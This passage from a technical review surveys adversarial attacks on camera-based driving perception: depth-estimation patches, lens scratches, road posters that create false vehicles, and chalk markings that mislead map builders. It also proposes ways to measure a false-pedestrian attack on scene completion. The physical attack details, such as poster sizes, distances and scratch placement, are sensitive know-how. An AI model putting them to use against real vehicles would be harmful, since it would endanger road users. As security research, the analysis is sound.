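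*PointCA* also reports how separate classifiers labelled the completed shapes. For the basic attack on PCN, the accuracy of PointNet++ fell from 77.9% to 16.7%, but it assigned only 43% of the shapes to the intended class. It assigned the remaining 40% or so to other classes. Averaged over all the tests, the attack produced the intended class about 32% of the time. The second version's success rate ranged from about 50% on VRCNet to 12–15% on GRNet, little better than a random choice among ten classes. Spoiling a completion was much easier than turning it into a chosen object, which an attacker would have to do to create a false pedestrian.

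Changes computed to fool point cloud classifiers worked no better against the completion models than random noise, with ratios between 4.5 and 5.2. An attack on a depth estimator or detector may therefore not work on scene completion, even when the models take the same kind of input.

Three simple defences helped to varying degrees. One randomly discards points, and the other two remove points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. At the larger movement limit, the most effective defence, statistical outlier removal, still left PCN's error 47% above normal and the other three models' errors at about two and a half times normal. It also raised the error on unaltered inputs by 8–17%. The attacker did not adapt the movements to any of the filters, so these results probably overstate how well the defences work.

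For scene completion, the most relevant part of *PointCA* is that small changes to the visible side of an object altered the model's guess about the hidden side. An attack on the pedestrian-behind-a-van case would exploit the same dependence. But a camera model differs in several ways:

- The *PointCA* attacker moves 3D points directly. A camera attacker changes pixels, and the model then has to turn the altered pixels into positions in space.
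- Every input in the experiments already contains an object. The attack changes what that object becomes and never creates one in an empty scene.
- The completed object stands alone. In a street, the road, the van and other visible surfaces also influence what the model predicts for a hidden space.
- The point cloud models output shapes without class labels, so the attacker has to aim for a geometric match. Scene completion models give a probability for each class in each voxel, which gives PGD a more direct objective.

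The class probabilities make the optimisation easier, but the other differences mostly make the attack harder. *PointCA* therefore supports the idea that completion can be vulnerable, but it does not estimate how often an image-based attack would succeed.

### Why standard scores hide a false pedestrian

The 81 voxels of a false pedestrian barely change IoU. Suppose that 5% of the grid is really occupied and that a model scores an IoU of 47%, with equal numbers of false positives and misses. It then has about 67,050 true positives, and the union of predicted and true voxels contains about 142,660. Adding the false pedestrian changes the score to

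67,050 / (142,660 + 81) = 46.97%.

If the attack also happened to make the model detect about 38 real road or wall voxels that it had previously missed, IoU would return to 47%, even though its output now included a person in the road. IoU would also be unchanged if the attack relabelled 81 voxels of a van as "person", because IoU ignores class.

Larger voxels do not solve the problem. *WeatherOcc3D* (2026) uses a multi-camera benchmark with a 200 × 200 × 16 grid of 0.4 m voxels. By volume, the same pedestrian fills about 10 of the 640,000 voxels, or 0.0016%.

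Class scores are more sensitive. If a frame contains one real pedestrian and the model predicts all 81 voxels correctly, its person IoU is 81/81, or 100%. One false pedestrian of equal size adds 81 false positives and halves the score:

81 / (81 + 81 + 0) = 50%.

Real models start with much lower scores. With a person IoU of 7% and equal numbers of false positives and misses, the same false pedestrian would lower the score to about 4.6%, which looks like a small change in an already poor result. Benchmarks also combine voxels from many frames before calculating IoU, so one dangerous error among thousands of frames would not noticeably change the score.

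Person IoU cannot measure an attack's effect on an empty street, the most natural place to test for false pedestrians. If there are no real people and the model predicts none, the formula gives 0/0. If the attack makes the model predict people, the score is zero whether the output contains one false voxel or a crowd. IoU also cannot distinguish 81 false voxels scattered across the scene from 81 that form an upright figure in the car's path.

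Wang, Tan and colleagues recognised a related problem in indoor scenes. More than 90% of the space in their scenes was empty, and walls, floors and ceilings dominated the rest, so a model could score well by concentrating on these easy parts. They changed how they divided their data to give small objects and furniture more weight. This helps when comparing ordinary models, but researchers studying an attack also need to know whether a particular object appeared in a particular place.

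### What a success measure should count

A better measure would count objects. It could treat each group of touching "person" voxels above a minimum size as one object, and count any object within a set distance of the chosen location. Requiring the object to overlap the target column would be too strict, because a shift of only 60 cm eliminates the overlap.

The count should include only locations where the model reports no object before the attack. The success rate is then

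locations with a false object only after the attack / locations without one before it.

Suppose researchers choose 200 empty locations and the model already predicts a pedestrian at 10 of them. If the attack makes the model predict one at 67 of the remaining 190, its success rate is 35%. If random noise of the same strength does so at 4 of the 190, about 2% would probably have changed without a computed attack. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage* measures the reverse, the share of vehicles detected with normal paint that the detector misses when they are camouflaged.

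No single minimum size or distance is obviously right. Success also had no precise definition for the completed shapes in *PointCA*, so *PointCA* reported success rates across a range of thresholds. A scene completion study could do the same, which would prevent researchers from choosing the threshold that makes an attack or a defence look best.

Studies need to report results for visible and hidden locations separately. Han and colleagues describe labelling visible voxels and completing hidden ones as two different sub-tasks, and an attack might succeed at only one of them. The benchmark labels may not show whether hidden locations are really empty. Researchers could use a simulator, where they know the contents of every voxel, or choose hidden locations that the car's lidar scanned from another position.

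An attack with a high success rate could still be crude and disrupt the whole scene. A study should therefore also report how many other objects appear or disappear and how many voxels outside the target change class. For a moving car, it should record how many consecutive frames contain the false object and whether the planner brakes or changes course.

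## Attacks on the depth estimate

An attacker who controls the estimated depth map can partly control the scene that VoxFormer or VisHall3D completes. MonoScene doesn't use a depth map, so the attacks in this section are only indirectly relevant to it. Researchers have tested depth attacks with perturbations, printed patches, ordinary roadside objects, projected light and scratched lenses. Most of these tests changed the estimated distance of a real object.

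### Too near or too far

A depth network that underestimates distance can place a surface in open road, which helps a false-object attack. For example, it might place a wall at 10 m when the wall is 20 m away. Overestimating distance moves a surface beyond its true position, and the completion model may then treat that position as free space, which helps a removal attack.

Many studies report only the size of the depth error, not whether the estimate was too near or too far. The effect also depends on what the affected pixels show. An estimate that is too near creates a false obstacle on an empty road, whereas on a real car it moves an obstacle that the driving system already had to handle. The reconstructed car also shrinks, because the pinhole formulas multiply width and height by the estimated distance. A car 1.8 m wide at 20 m becomes 1.26 m wide if the network places it at 14 m.

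The same formulas limit what a pattern lying flat on the road can do. Let h be the camera's height, and suppose the network underestimates the distance to a point on the road by a fraction r. The point's estimated position is then (1 − r)h below the camera, or

rh above the road.

With a camera 1.65 m above the road, underestimating the road's depth by 43% makes its surface appear 0.71 m too high. No underestimate can make it appear higher than the camera. A flat pattern could produce a low obstacle this way, but to produce the head of a 1.8 m adult, the attacker would also have to change the estimated depth of whatever is visible above the road, such as a wall.

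### Perturbations that add and move surfaces

In 2020, Wong and colleagues tested whether invisible changes to an image could produce a depth map of the attacker's choice. For an image x, a depth network f and a target depth map d*, they looked for the perturbation v that minimised

|f(x + v) − d*| / d*

over the whole image, with a limit on the change to each pixel value. They tested 200 street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset, mainly on the depth network Monodepth2. At the largest limit, 0.02, they could make whole scenes appear 10% nearer or farther and miss the target distances by less than about 0.5%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is about 5 levels on the 0–255 scale. The two directions needed about the same amount of noise.

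The attack could also add surfaces. When its target was the depth map of a different street, walls and vegetation appeared in the predictions for open streets. This took about twice as much noise as the 10% rescaling. The main evidence is four example scenes, which do not show how often the attack would work at a chosen place.

Attacks that move objects come closer to creating a false pedestrian. Wong and colleagues shifted single objects sideways by about 8% across the image while keeping the rest of the predicted scene the same. One example moved a cyclist directly in front of the camera car. The network predicted a cyclist-shaped surface where there was no cyclist, although the attack also removed the real cyclist from its true position in the prediction. The result was only a shape, because a depth map doesn't classify objects.

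Some targets were harder to reach than others. Attacks meant to flip the predicted scene upside down left an error of about 15%, because the networks had learned to predict near surfaces in the lower half of the image. A false pedestrian standing on the road would be consistent with that pattern. However, the predicted depth of people was harder to change than that of vehicles. Attacks meant to move all the people in a scene 10% nearer or farther left an error of about 6%, compared with about 1% for vehicles.

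Wong and colleagues concluded that these perturbations could not cause harm outside research. Each took about 12 seconds to compute for a single image. Perturbations computed for one network did not work on another, although a perturbation optimised for two networks together fooled both. The conclusion was reasonable for digital perturbations, but later attackers found ways to avoid computing a new pattern for every image.

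The car that Zhang and colleagues moved from 20 m to 80 m in the same year is an example of a far error.

### From printed patches to a false manhole

*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) describes a printed pattern that, when placed in a real scene, caused wrong depth estimates in the area around it. The researchers believed this was the first physical attack on depth estimation. They optimised the pattern over changes in position, size and perspective so that it did not depend on one exact view.

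Suryanto and colleagues explicitly designed their manhole-cover patch to appear too near, by pushing the estimated distance of its own area towards zero. They also designed it to make a segmentation model, which labels each pixel with a class, mistake the road for something a car cannot drive over. The permitted false classes are buildings, walls, fences, poles, people and vehicles. Further terms in the objective keep the pattern smooth and similar to photographs of real manhole covers.

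They computed and tested the patch on 2,656 images from CARLA, a driving simulator, with Monodepth2 as the depth network and DDRNet as the segmentation model. Estimated distances within the patch changed by 43% on average, compared with 3% for an ordinary manhole cover or a random pattern. The area where the error exceeded 25% was more than twice the size of the patch. DDRNet assigned one of the chosen obstacle classes to 96% of the road pixels under the patch, and to none under the ordinary cover. The 96% figure does not measure how often a car would have stopped, or how many pixels were labelled "person".

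When Suryanto and colleagues recomputed the patch for other pairs of models, the depth error ranged from 24% to 43% and the segmentation success from 93% to 99%. These are white-box results for each pair, so they do not show that one patch would work on a car whose models the attacker does not know.

The patch worked only at very short range. In a simulated approach, it began to affect depth at 2.4 m and segmentation at 2.2 m. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 2.4 m in about 0.3 seconds. The simulated camera was also only 1 m above the road. A camera mounted at 1.65 m, with a focal length of 700 pixels and an image 370 pixels tall with the horizon in the middle, sees no road nearer than about 6 m, so it would not see the patch at the distance where it worked. The study shows that a single pattern can alter depth and class together, but its "physical" test also took place in CARLA, not with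 a printed patch on a real road.

### Patches and textures on real objects

Most other work from this period tries to make a network misjudge a real object. Suryanto and colleagues describe APARATE as a patch attack that sacrifices stealth for a stronger effect. Because a patch often affects only its immediate surroundings, *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* aims to change the estimated depth of the whole target. Its method produced an average error of 18 m on a target car. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zheng (2024) covered model vehicles with printed 3D textures and reported errors of over 10 m.

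These figures are large, but they all concern vehicles that were actually present. The attacker also needs access to the vehicle whose estimated distance they want to change, or must supply a vehicle themselves.

In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected a computed light pattern onto the target, without attaching anything to it. They tried candidate patterns in the real scene and used the resulting depth maps to choose the next ones, so the search accounted for the projector and the surroundings. Parts of real objects vanished from the depth map, which makes this a removal attack.

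### Misleading perspective with ordinary objects

An attacker may not need a computed pattern. In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) changed the estimated depth of one object by placing an ordinary object elsewhere in the scene. In their example, a clump of grass changes the estimated distance of a tree.

The method exploits the perspective cues that help a network estimate distance from one image. Zheng and colleagues calculated which pixels most affected Monodepth2's depth estimates for a road sign and a car. The pixels that affected the sign were mainly on the pavement and distant trees, while those that affected the car were mainly on the road and a nearby building. If an added object resembles the target in structure or texture but stands at a different distance, the network may treat the two as related and give the target the wrong depth.

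The attacker first selects an object from nine types, including barrier poles, ladders, bins and traffic signs. Software inserts a 3D model of it into photographs of the scene, with suitable lighting and shadows, and repeatedly changes its position and orientation. The search looks for the placement that maximises

Σ |D(u, v) − D′(u, v)|

over the target's pixels (u, v), where D is the original depth map and D′ is the one with the object added. It also covers different vehicle movements and lighting conditions, so that the effect does not depend on one frame. The attacker needs the camera's parameters and the network's depth output, but not its internal parameters.

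Zheng and colleagues report that the attack increased the mean depth error by more than 14 m. In a driving simulation, it led to compromised lane changes, sudden braking and collisions. The formula uses an absolute value, so it counts underestimates and overestimates of depth equally. Some underestimates could be expected to cause sudden braking, but the braking does not prove that the network placed an obstacle in empty space.

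A scene completion model is correct to mark voxels as occupied where the added grass stands. An experiment would therefore have to look for false voxels elsewhere, and use the same grass in an arbitrary position as a control.

### Objects generated to fit the scene

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, used objects that have a computed appearance but look natural on a street, such as traffic cones and piles of leaves. Their attack divides the image into candidate areas and measures how strongly small changes in each area affect the target's estimated depth. It then generates objects in the most influential areas, which need not touch the target.

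A language model that can also process images suggests a plausible object for each area, and a diffusion model draws it. Diffusion models create pictures by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. During these steps, the attack steers the picture towards a low value of

L = ‖f_T(z) − λ f_T(x)‖²,

where x is the original image, z is the image with the added object, and f_T is the estimated depth of the target's pixels. Chen and colleagues set λ = 2 throughout, so the attack tries to double the target's estimated distance. It is therefore a far attack.

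Applying the gradient of L directly tended to produce unnatural textures, so Chen and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the diffusion model's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the model's output responds to small changes in its input. This strengthens changes that correspond to recognisable image content and weakens those that resemble noise.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on 459 KITTI scenes and five depth networks: Monodepth2, DepthHints, ManyDepth, MonoDEVSNet and DepthAnything. On average across the networks, one added object increased the target's estimated distance by 14%, two by 26%, three by 36% and four by 46%. AdvRM, an earlier patch disguised as a road marking, increased it by 18%. Chen and colleagues say that their method consistently outperforms AdvRM, but with one object it did worse on three of the five networks, so its advantage came partly from using more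 objects.

The controls support the claim that the computed appearance matters. Objects drawn by the same diffusion model without the attack objective reduced Monodepth2's depth estimate by at most 4%. Four computed objects increased it by 12% in random places and by 59% in the selected places.

The physical tests again used Monodepth2, with single printed objects placed in front of a test vehicle's camera. The table gives the increase in the target's estimated distance.

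| Target | Printed object | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | manhole cover | 21% | 18% |
| Pedestrian | traffic cone | 55% | 42% |
| Vehicle | pile of leaves | 14% | 11% |

A 42% increase in estimated depth would place a pedestrian who is 10 m away at 14.2 m. Chen and colleagues suggest that people are easier to misplace because they are less prominent in the image and depth networks have weaker priors about them. Three set-ups are too few to settle this, and Wong and colleagues found people harder to manipulate with perturbations.

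With λ below 1, the same formula could be used to make a target appear closer, and the target could be a patch of road instead of an object. Chen and colleagues reported neither variation, so their success in making people appear farther away does not show how well the method would make an empty surface appear closer. Their attack also needs gradients from the depth network, and they leave a black-box version to future work.

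### Scratches that act only in bright light

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these attacks, SLASH, which uses small scratches on the camera lens or its protective cover. When a compact bright light such as a headlight shines through a scratch, the camera records a streak across the image, which the depth network treats as part of the scene. Without a suitable light, the scratch has almost no effect.

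The attacker cannot draw an arbitrary streak. If q is a point on the scratch's line as projected into the image, s is a unit vector along that line and r is the position of the light, the centre of the streak is

c = q + ((r − q) · s) s.

This is the point on the line closest to the light. The streak runs along the line, and its length depends mainly on how far out of focus the scratch is. The attacker chooses only an angle and an offset for each scratch, so the standard two-scratch attack has four adjustable numbers. He and colleagues searched for good values by testing 100 combinations on a sequence of frames, without using gradients. The attacker needs temporary access to the camera, approximate knowledge of its optics and a model to test the scratches on.

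The digital tests used three depth networks and 892 frames from 33 scenes in nuScenes, another driving dataset. He and colleagues optimised the scratches to make a chosen vehicle appear either nearer or farther. In the table, the "no attack" column shows each network's average error relative to the true distance. The other columns show how much the scratches changed that error, in percentage points. Negative values mean the vehicle appeared nearer.

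| Network | Light | No attack | Random scratches | Near attack | Far attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | day | +9.6 | −3.0 | −20.3 | +14.3 |
| Monodepth2 | night | −11.2 | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
| md4all | day | +6.6 | −1.1 | −15.7 | +11.5 |
| md4all | night | +13.9 | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | day | −0.4 | −0.6 | −9.3 | +5.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | night | +2.9 | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |

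A smaller shift can produce a larger position error. At night, md4all would place a vehicle 20 m away at about 22.8 m without an attack and 16.3 m with the near attack. Monodepth2's shift was smaller, but the network already underestimated distances at night, so under the same attack it would place the vehicle at about 11.9 m.

A scratch has to work on vehicles the attacker has not seen. On new scenes with vehicles at similar distances and angles, the scratches kept 24% to 92% of their original effect. Scratches optimised for one depth network also affected the others. For example, those computed for md4all made Monodepth2 estimate vehicles as 19.1 points nearer at night. The perturbations of 2020 did not transfer, but they were a different type of attack and were tested on different networks.

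He and colleagues also tested three single-camera 3D object detectors. The estimated distance to detected vehicles changed by at most 8.5 points, much less than in the depth networks. He and colleagues suggest that the detectors have learned typical object sizes, which reduces the effect. A completion model might have some of the same protection for familiar objects, but nobody has tested this.

In physical tests, He and colleagues mounted two cameras together, one behind a scratched cover and one behind a clean cover, and drove a car towards them. The attack worked with both acrylic and glass covers, and its effect was strongest when the car was 15 to 30 m away. In one daytime test, md4all's estimate moved from about 20 m to 26 m, while at night the same network's estimates moved nearer. He and colleagues reported shifts of roughly 4.7 m by day and 7.0 m at night. They cite errors of 10.1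 m for *π-Jack* and 10.4 m for Zheng's textures in physical tests, but the test conditions differed too much to rank the attacks.

There was no lidar, so the clean camera's depth estimate served as the reference. With clean covers on both cameras, the two estimates differed by 3.3% for md4all at night. With the scratched cover on and the car's lights off, the average change was 0.1%, which is good evidence that the light and the scratch together caused the larger shifts.

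In the digital tests, a 5° error in engraving the scratches left at least 76% of the attack's effect. However, several bright lights can create enough streaks to hide the intended one. He and colleagues have not tested cameras behind a windscreen, where the distance and curvature of the glass could change the streak.

The light usually comes from the vehicle whose distance the attacker wants to change, and the streak follows that vehicle. SLASH is therefore better suited to misplacing a car than to creating a false pedestrian on an empty road. However, in a separate stereo-camera test, scratching one cover produced a false surface about 2 m away where the real surface was 21 m away.

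### Whether a depth error would become false voxels

The table classifies the attacks by the direction of the errors they were designed to cause or that researchers reported.

| Study | What the attacker changes | Direction | Tested outside a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | pixel values | both, including added surfaces | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | pixel values | far for the chosen car | no |
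| Suryanto and colleagues | a patch on the road | near | no |
| Zheng and colleagues | an ordinary object | either | yes |
| Chen and colleagues | a generated object | far | yes |
| Kusakabe and colleagues | projected light | far, as parts of objects vanish | yes |
| He and colleagues | the lens or its cover | both, on real vehicles | yes |

The clearest attempts to make a single-camera depth estimate show a near surface in empty space are digital or simulated. Several further conditions would have to be met for such a surface to become a false object in a completed scene.

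The attack could work only if the completion model took its depth from the attacked image alone, which VoxFormer and VisHall3D did not do in their main tests. Even a single-camera version might use a depth network on which the attack fails.

The false surface would also need a coherent shape. An adult 10 m away covers roughly 5,300 pixels at a focal length of 700 pixels. For those pixels to form a figure no more than 0.6 m deep, their estimated distances would have to agree to within about 6%. He and colleagues measured the mean depth inside a vehicle's region, and Chen and colleagues summed the changes over the target. Neither number shows whether the pixels would form a solid figure or scatter along their lines of sight.

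The size of the shift also matters. A depth estimate that is 30% too short moves a surface 3 m closer at a distance of 10 m and 6 m closer at 20 m. VisHall3D's tolerance is 3.5 m, so it would treat the real surface as visible at 10 m, and image evidence for that surface could compete with the false one. At 20 m, it would treat the real surface as hidden. VoxFormer's correction network might remove the false surface.

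A false surface that survived would still need person-like image features to become a false pedestrian. Suryanto and colleagues' patch suggests an attacker might achieve both, because adding the class objective did not reduce its 43% depth error. However, they attacked two separate networks and accepted any of several obstacle classes.

None of these studies ran a scene completion model, and no one appears to have published a measurement of how many false voxels a deliberate depth error produces. Researchers could start without attacking an image, by inserting a person-shaped surface directly into the depth map of an empty street, varying its distance and roughness, and counting the resulting occupied voxels and "person" labels in the output. If even a perfect false surface produced no false object in the output, a depth attack alone would be unlikely to work. If it did produce one, researchers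 could then test whether a perturbation or a printed object can create an accurate enough surface.

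## Attacks that create false objects in camera-based 3D detectors and maps

A depth attack can at most give a driving system a false surface with no class. Attacks on 3D detectors have made them detect whole vehicles that do not exist, at places the attacker chose. The detectors discussed here first turn the images into a top-down grid of features, called a bird's-eye view (BEV), which requires much the same lifting step as scene completion.

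### Posters on the road

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Creating Attack against Vision-based BEV Space 3D Object Detection* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues showed that one flat poster on the road can make a camera-based 3D detector report an object that is not there. They optimised the poster's pixels directly, and the result looks like meaningless graffiti. The same poster, now known as AdvPoster, worked across different scenes, viewpoints and distances.

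A human driver would notice the poster, though. Each round of training also produces only one poster, so a manufacturer that obtained a copy could train its detectors to ignore it. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) designed AdvRoad to avoid both weaknesses by producing many different posters that look like patches of ordinary road.

AdvRoad has two stages. Stage 1 trains a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a poster. During training, a discriminator compares the posters with more than 2,000 drone photographs of real road, while the detector under attack processes street scenes with the posters drawn in at the correct perspective. The generator learns to make posters that the discriminator classifies as real road and on which the detector reports a vehicle. Stage 2 leaves the generator unchanged and searches for the random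 numbers that produce the most effective poster for one scene. The search stays close to its starting point so that the poster still looks like road.

On one version of the detector BEVDet, posters taken straight from stage 1 succeeded in 23.4% of attempts. Posters found by searching the output of a generator trained only to imitate road succeeded in 26.7%, so some textures that could pass for real road can apparently trigger the detector. The two stages together reached 62.6%.

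That last figure comes from a digital test in which the software tailored a new poster to every image. An attacker can tailor a printed poster to a particular place, but not to the traffic and light when a car arrives, so a printed poster would probably succeed less often.

### Success by detector and distance

The main tests used nuScenes images and the detectors BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer, each with either ResNet-50 or Swin-Tiny as its image network. BEVDet4D also uses earlier frames. Each test consisted of 2,000 attempts, in which software drew a poster 2 m wide and 4 m long on the road, 7–10 m in front of or behind the car. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the detector reported an object within 2 m of the poster's centre.

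| Detector | No poster | Random pattern | Picture of a vehicle | AdvRoad | AdvPoster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 62.6 | 91.0 |
| BEVDet, Swin-Tiny | 1.2 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 60.2 | 91.8 |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 86.9 |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-Tiny | 1.2 | 1.4 | 23.4 | 39.1 | 92.7 |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 | 82.6 |
| BEVFormer, Swin-Tiny | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 | 83.9 |

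Making its posters look like road lowered AdvRoad's score by between 28 and 54 percentage points compared with AdvPoster. The researchers judged how well the posters blended in by using LPIPS, an automatic measure of how similar two images look, and did not ask human drivers.

An ordinary picture of a vehicle, printed flat, also fooled the detectors surprisingly often. On the ResNet-50 version of BEVDet4D, it did almost as well as AdvRoad, so an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed may not need a computed pattern.

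The 2 m limit is generous, since it reaches from the centre of the poster to either end. With a 0.5 m limit, AdvRoad's success rate was between 8% and 29%. AdvRoad's posters were all designed to create false vehicles, which block the lane wherever they appear, so imprecise placement matters less than it would for a false pedestrian at a chosen spot.

On KITTI images, AdvRoad worked best with the poster 9–10 m away. Closer up, the camera may not capture the whole poster, and farther away the poster covers too few pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels mounted 1.65 m above the road, the poster is about 140 pixels wide and 48 tall when centred at 10 m, but only 70 wide and 12 tall at 20 m, so it loses almost 90% of its area and looks much flatter. Making the poster larger helps only up to a point. With the ResNet-50 version of BEVDet, the success rate rose from 31.3% for a 1.5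 × 3 m poster to 67.6% for a 2 × 5 m one.

A car travelling at 30 km/h covers the stretch from 10 m to 7 m in about 0.36 seconds, during which a system that processes ten frames a second would capture three or four frames of the poster. This may be enough to trigger braking, but the main tests scored single moments and did not measure how long a false vehicle lasted.

Wang, He and colleagues also tested posters on detectors other than the ones they were computed on. They could use only stage 1 of the attack, because stage 2 needs access to the target detector. For posters moved between the four BEVDet and BEVDet4D models, the success rate was at least 8.5%, and it reached 25.5% in one case where both detectors used Swin-Tiny. Posters computed on BEVFormer did much worse against these models, with a low of 2.4%, hardly above the rate with no poster. BEVDet lifts image features using an estimated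 depth for each pixel, whereas BEVFormer lifts them without one. If this difference explains the lower success rate, an attack computed on BEVDet would be more likely to work on OC-SOP, which also spreads features according to estimated depth, than on MonoScene.

### Printed patterns and changing views

For the physical test, Wang, He and colleagues built a rig with a front camera, trained a detector for that camera and printed a poster on cheap banner fabric. The detector reported a false vehicle in 170 of 344 attempts in sunlight (49.4%), 78 of 276 in shade (28.3%) and 57 of 292 indoors (19.5%). The attack succeeded in 40.2% of attempts when the poster was wrinkled and 43.8% when it was partly covered. This damage usually moved the false vehicle without removing it. Colour mattered more, because the pattern differs only subtly from real road, and the researchers expect the attack to work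 poorly at night or in rain.

These numbers are good evidence that the effect survives printing. They do not show how a car would respond, because the tests included no planner and the attackers had trained the detector themselves. The reported physical results also do not include a count of false vehicles at the same places without the poster. *SABER*'s objects mainly disrupt the detection of real vehicles nearby, but one of its physical examples also produced a detection of a non-existent car.

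*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) examines how well a fixed pattern still works when the view changes. They reconstructed real scenes in 3D from photographs, attached a patch computed for one view, and rendered the scene from other positions. To check the renderings, they printed patches for seven objects, including traffic signs and a book, and photographed each from about 300 positions on average. They designed the patches to make an image classifier report a chosen wrong class.

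Within 1 m, the printed patches succeeded in 62.6% of nearly head-on views, 30.2% of views at 15–45° and 0.2% of views beyond 45°. At 1–3 m the angle made no consistent difference, and beyond 3 m success fell to 20–25%. Averaged over all positions, the success rate in the renderings almost exactly matched that of the printed patches, but the renderings overestimated success at long range. For nearly head-on views beyond 3 m, they gave 42%, compared with 25% for the printed patches. AdvRoad's digital results call for caution because they also rely on patterns drawn into images.

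In the renderings, patches computed for a single view had almost no effect from other views. Computing them over many positions, scales and perspectives made them work across a considerably wider range of views, and AdvRoad uses the same technique. Yuan and Zhang also tested patches meant to hide traffic signs from detectors in 28 Waymo driving scenes. As the view changed, the effect faded faster than it did for objects photographed from all around. It also faded unevenly, because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side.

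None of Yuan and Zhang's patches was meant to create an object, so it is an inference that road posters have similar limits. AdvRoad's effectiveness does decline with distance on KITTI, which supports that inference. A car driving straight towards a poster in its lane sees it from a fairly constant direction, which should help the attacker, but a car turning into the street would see it from a changing direction.

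### False boundaries in online maps

Some driving systems use an online map builder, which takes camera images as the car drives and outputs lines for lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. A false boundary across the lane could stop a car as effectively as a false vehicle.

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that attackers can exploit map builders' tendency to predict symmetric roads even where the real road is asymmetric. A flashlight or a patch at the roadside can cause this error. At a fork, for example, the map builder may predict that a diverging boundary continues straight. *TwinIR* (2026) reports that such attacks can fail when another boundary still reveals the shape of the road, so it adds a second attack position where that helps. Both attacks produce a false line that the model already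 tended to predict. An attacker trying to create a false pedestrian would not have this advantage, because completion models have learned that people are rare.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, looked for plausible changes to a scene, such as shadows or wet patches, that would mislead a map builder. Their method, MIRAGE, uses a diffusion model trained on driving images. It converts the camera images into the model's internal code, alters the code slightly and redraws the scene from it, then keeps adjusting the code in the direction that most misleads MapTR, the map builder under attack. The true road layout constrains the redrawing so the real lanes stay in place, and a further term steers the changes towards a description such as "a road with shadows".

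The attack is white-box. The researchers tested it on 100 nuScenes scenes for adding boundaries and 100 for removing them. They compared it with PGD pixel noise and with the roadside patch from *Asymmetry Vulnerability*. A "false stop" means a simple route planner stopped more than 5 m short of its goal or strayed more than 3.5 m sideways from its normal path.

| Method | Adding: change in boundaries per scene | Adding: false stops | Removing: boundaries suppressed | Removing: false stops |
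|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | +1.88 | 33% | 57.7% | 33% |
| Pixel noise | −1.82 | 25% | 72.0% | 34% |
| Roadside patch | −0.06 | 5% | 19.2% | 20% |

MIRAGE was the only method that increased the number of road boundaries MapTR detected, from about 9 per scene to almost 11. Steering it towards shadows raised the gain to 2.10 boundaries per scene, and steering it towards wet road raised it to 2.15. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that MapTR detects straight lines in shadows as road boundaries.

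Neither the boundary count nor the false stops show whether the extra boundaries appeared where the attacker wanted them. Map errors of any kind seem to disrupt the planner. Pixel noise meant to add boundaries reduced their number but still caused false stops in a quarter of scenes, and MIRAGE caused as many false stops when removing boundaries as when adding them.

The main results also lack a control in which the diffusion model redraws the scene without an attack. In a small test on three scenes, cutting the permitted change to about a sixth lowered boundary suppression only from 54.5% to 45.5%. Either very small changes are enough to hide boundaries, or the redrawing itself hides some. The same cut lowered the increase in boundaries from 45.8% to 12.5%, so adding boundaries depended much more on the attack.

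Two AI models rated 80–84% of MIRAGE's images as realistic, compared with 97–99% of the originals. But MIRAGE redraws the views of all six cameras, which somebody couldn't do by changing a street, so the researchers tried a crude physical version on a closed road at their university. They recorded the road from a car, ran MIRAGE on the recording, and copied the main patterns onto the asphalt in chalk. When they drove the road again, MapTR predicted a pedestrian crossing around the car and a fragment of boundary on the right, neither of which existed. In the boundary-removal test, the real centre divider disappeared from the map.

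The researchers ran the chalk test at one site and reported no success rate. They did not try arbitrary chalk drawings, which might also have confused MapTR. The attack was meant to create a false boundary, but the clearest false element was a crossing. Crossings are painted on the road, so chalk lines are easy to mistake for one.

Map elements are easier to fake than objects because they have no height. The closest equivalent in scene completion would be making the model label a strip of road as pavement. Nobody has tested this attack, but it would only have to change the class of voxels that are already occupied.

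### Whether a flat poster could gain volume

A detector reports a false car if it outputs just one box labelled as a car with a high enough confidence score. In a scene completion grid, a car 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall fills about 1,350 voxels, each with its own label.

A detector has learned how tall vehicles are, so it can predict a full-sized box from enough evidence of a vehicle, even if nothing is visible above the poster. This probably explains why a flat picture of a vehicle works so well.

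A voxel model would have to mark the empty space above the poster as occupied. Suppose the poster stretches from 8 m to 12 m ahead of a camera at height H = 1.65 m. A line of sight that passes at height h above the poster's near edge meets the road at a distance of

8H / (H − h).

That point lies on the poster only if h is at most H(1 − 8/12) = 0.55 m. MonoScene gives each voxel the features found along its line of sight, so the poster would directly supply features to fewer than three layers of voxels above it. The voxels for the upper part of the car would receive features from the road beyond the poster or from the background. The limit is approximate because the poster also affects features just beyond its edges.

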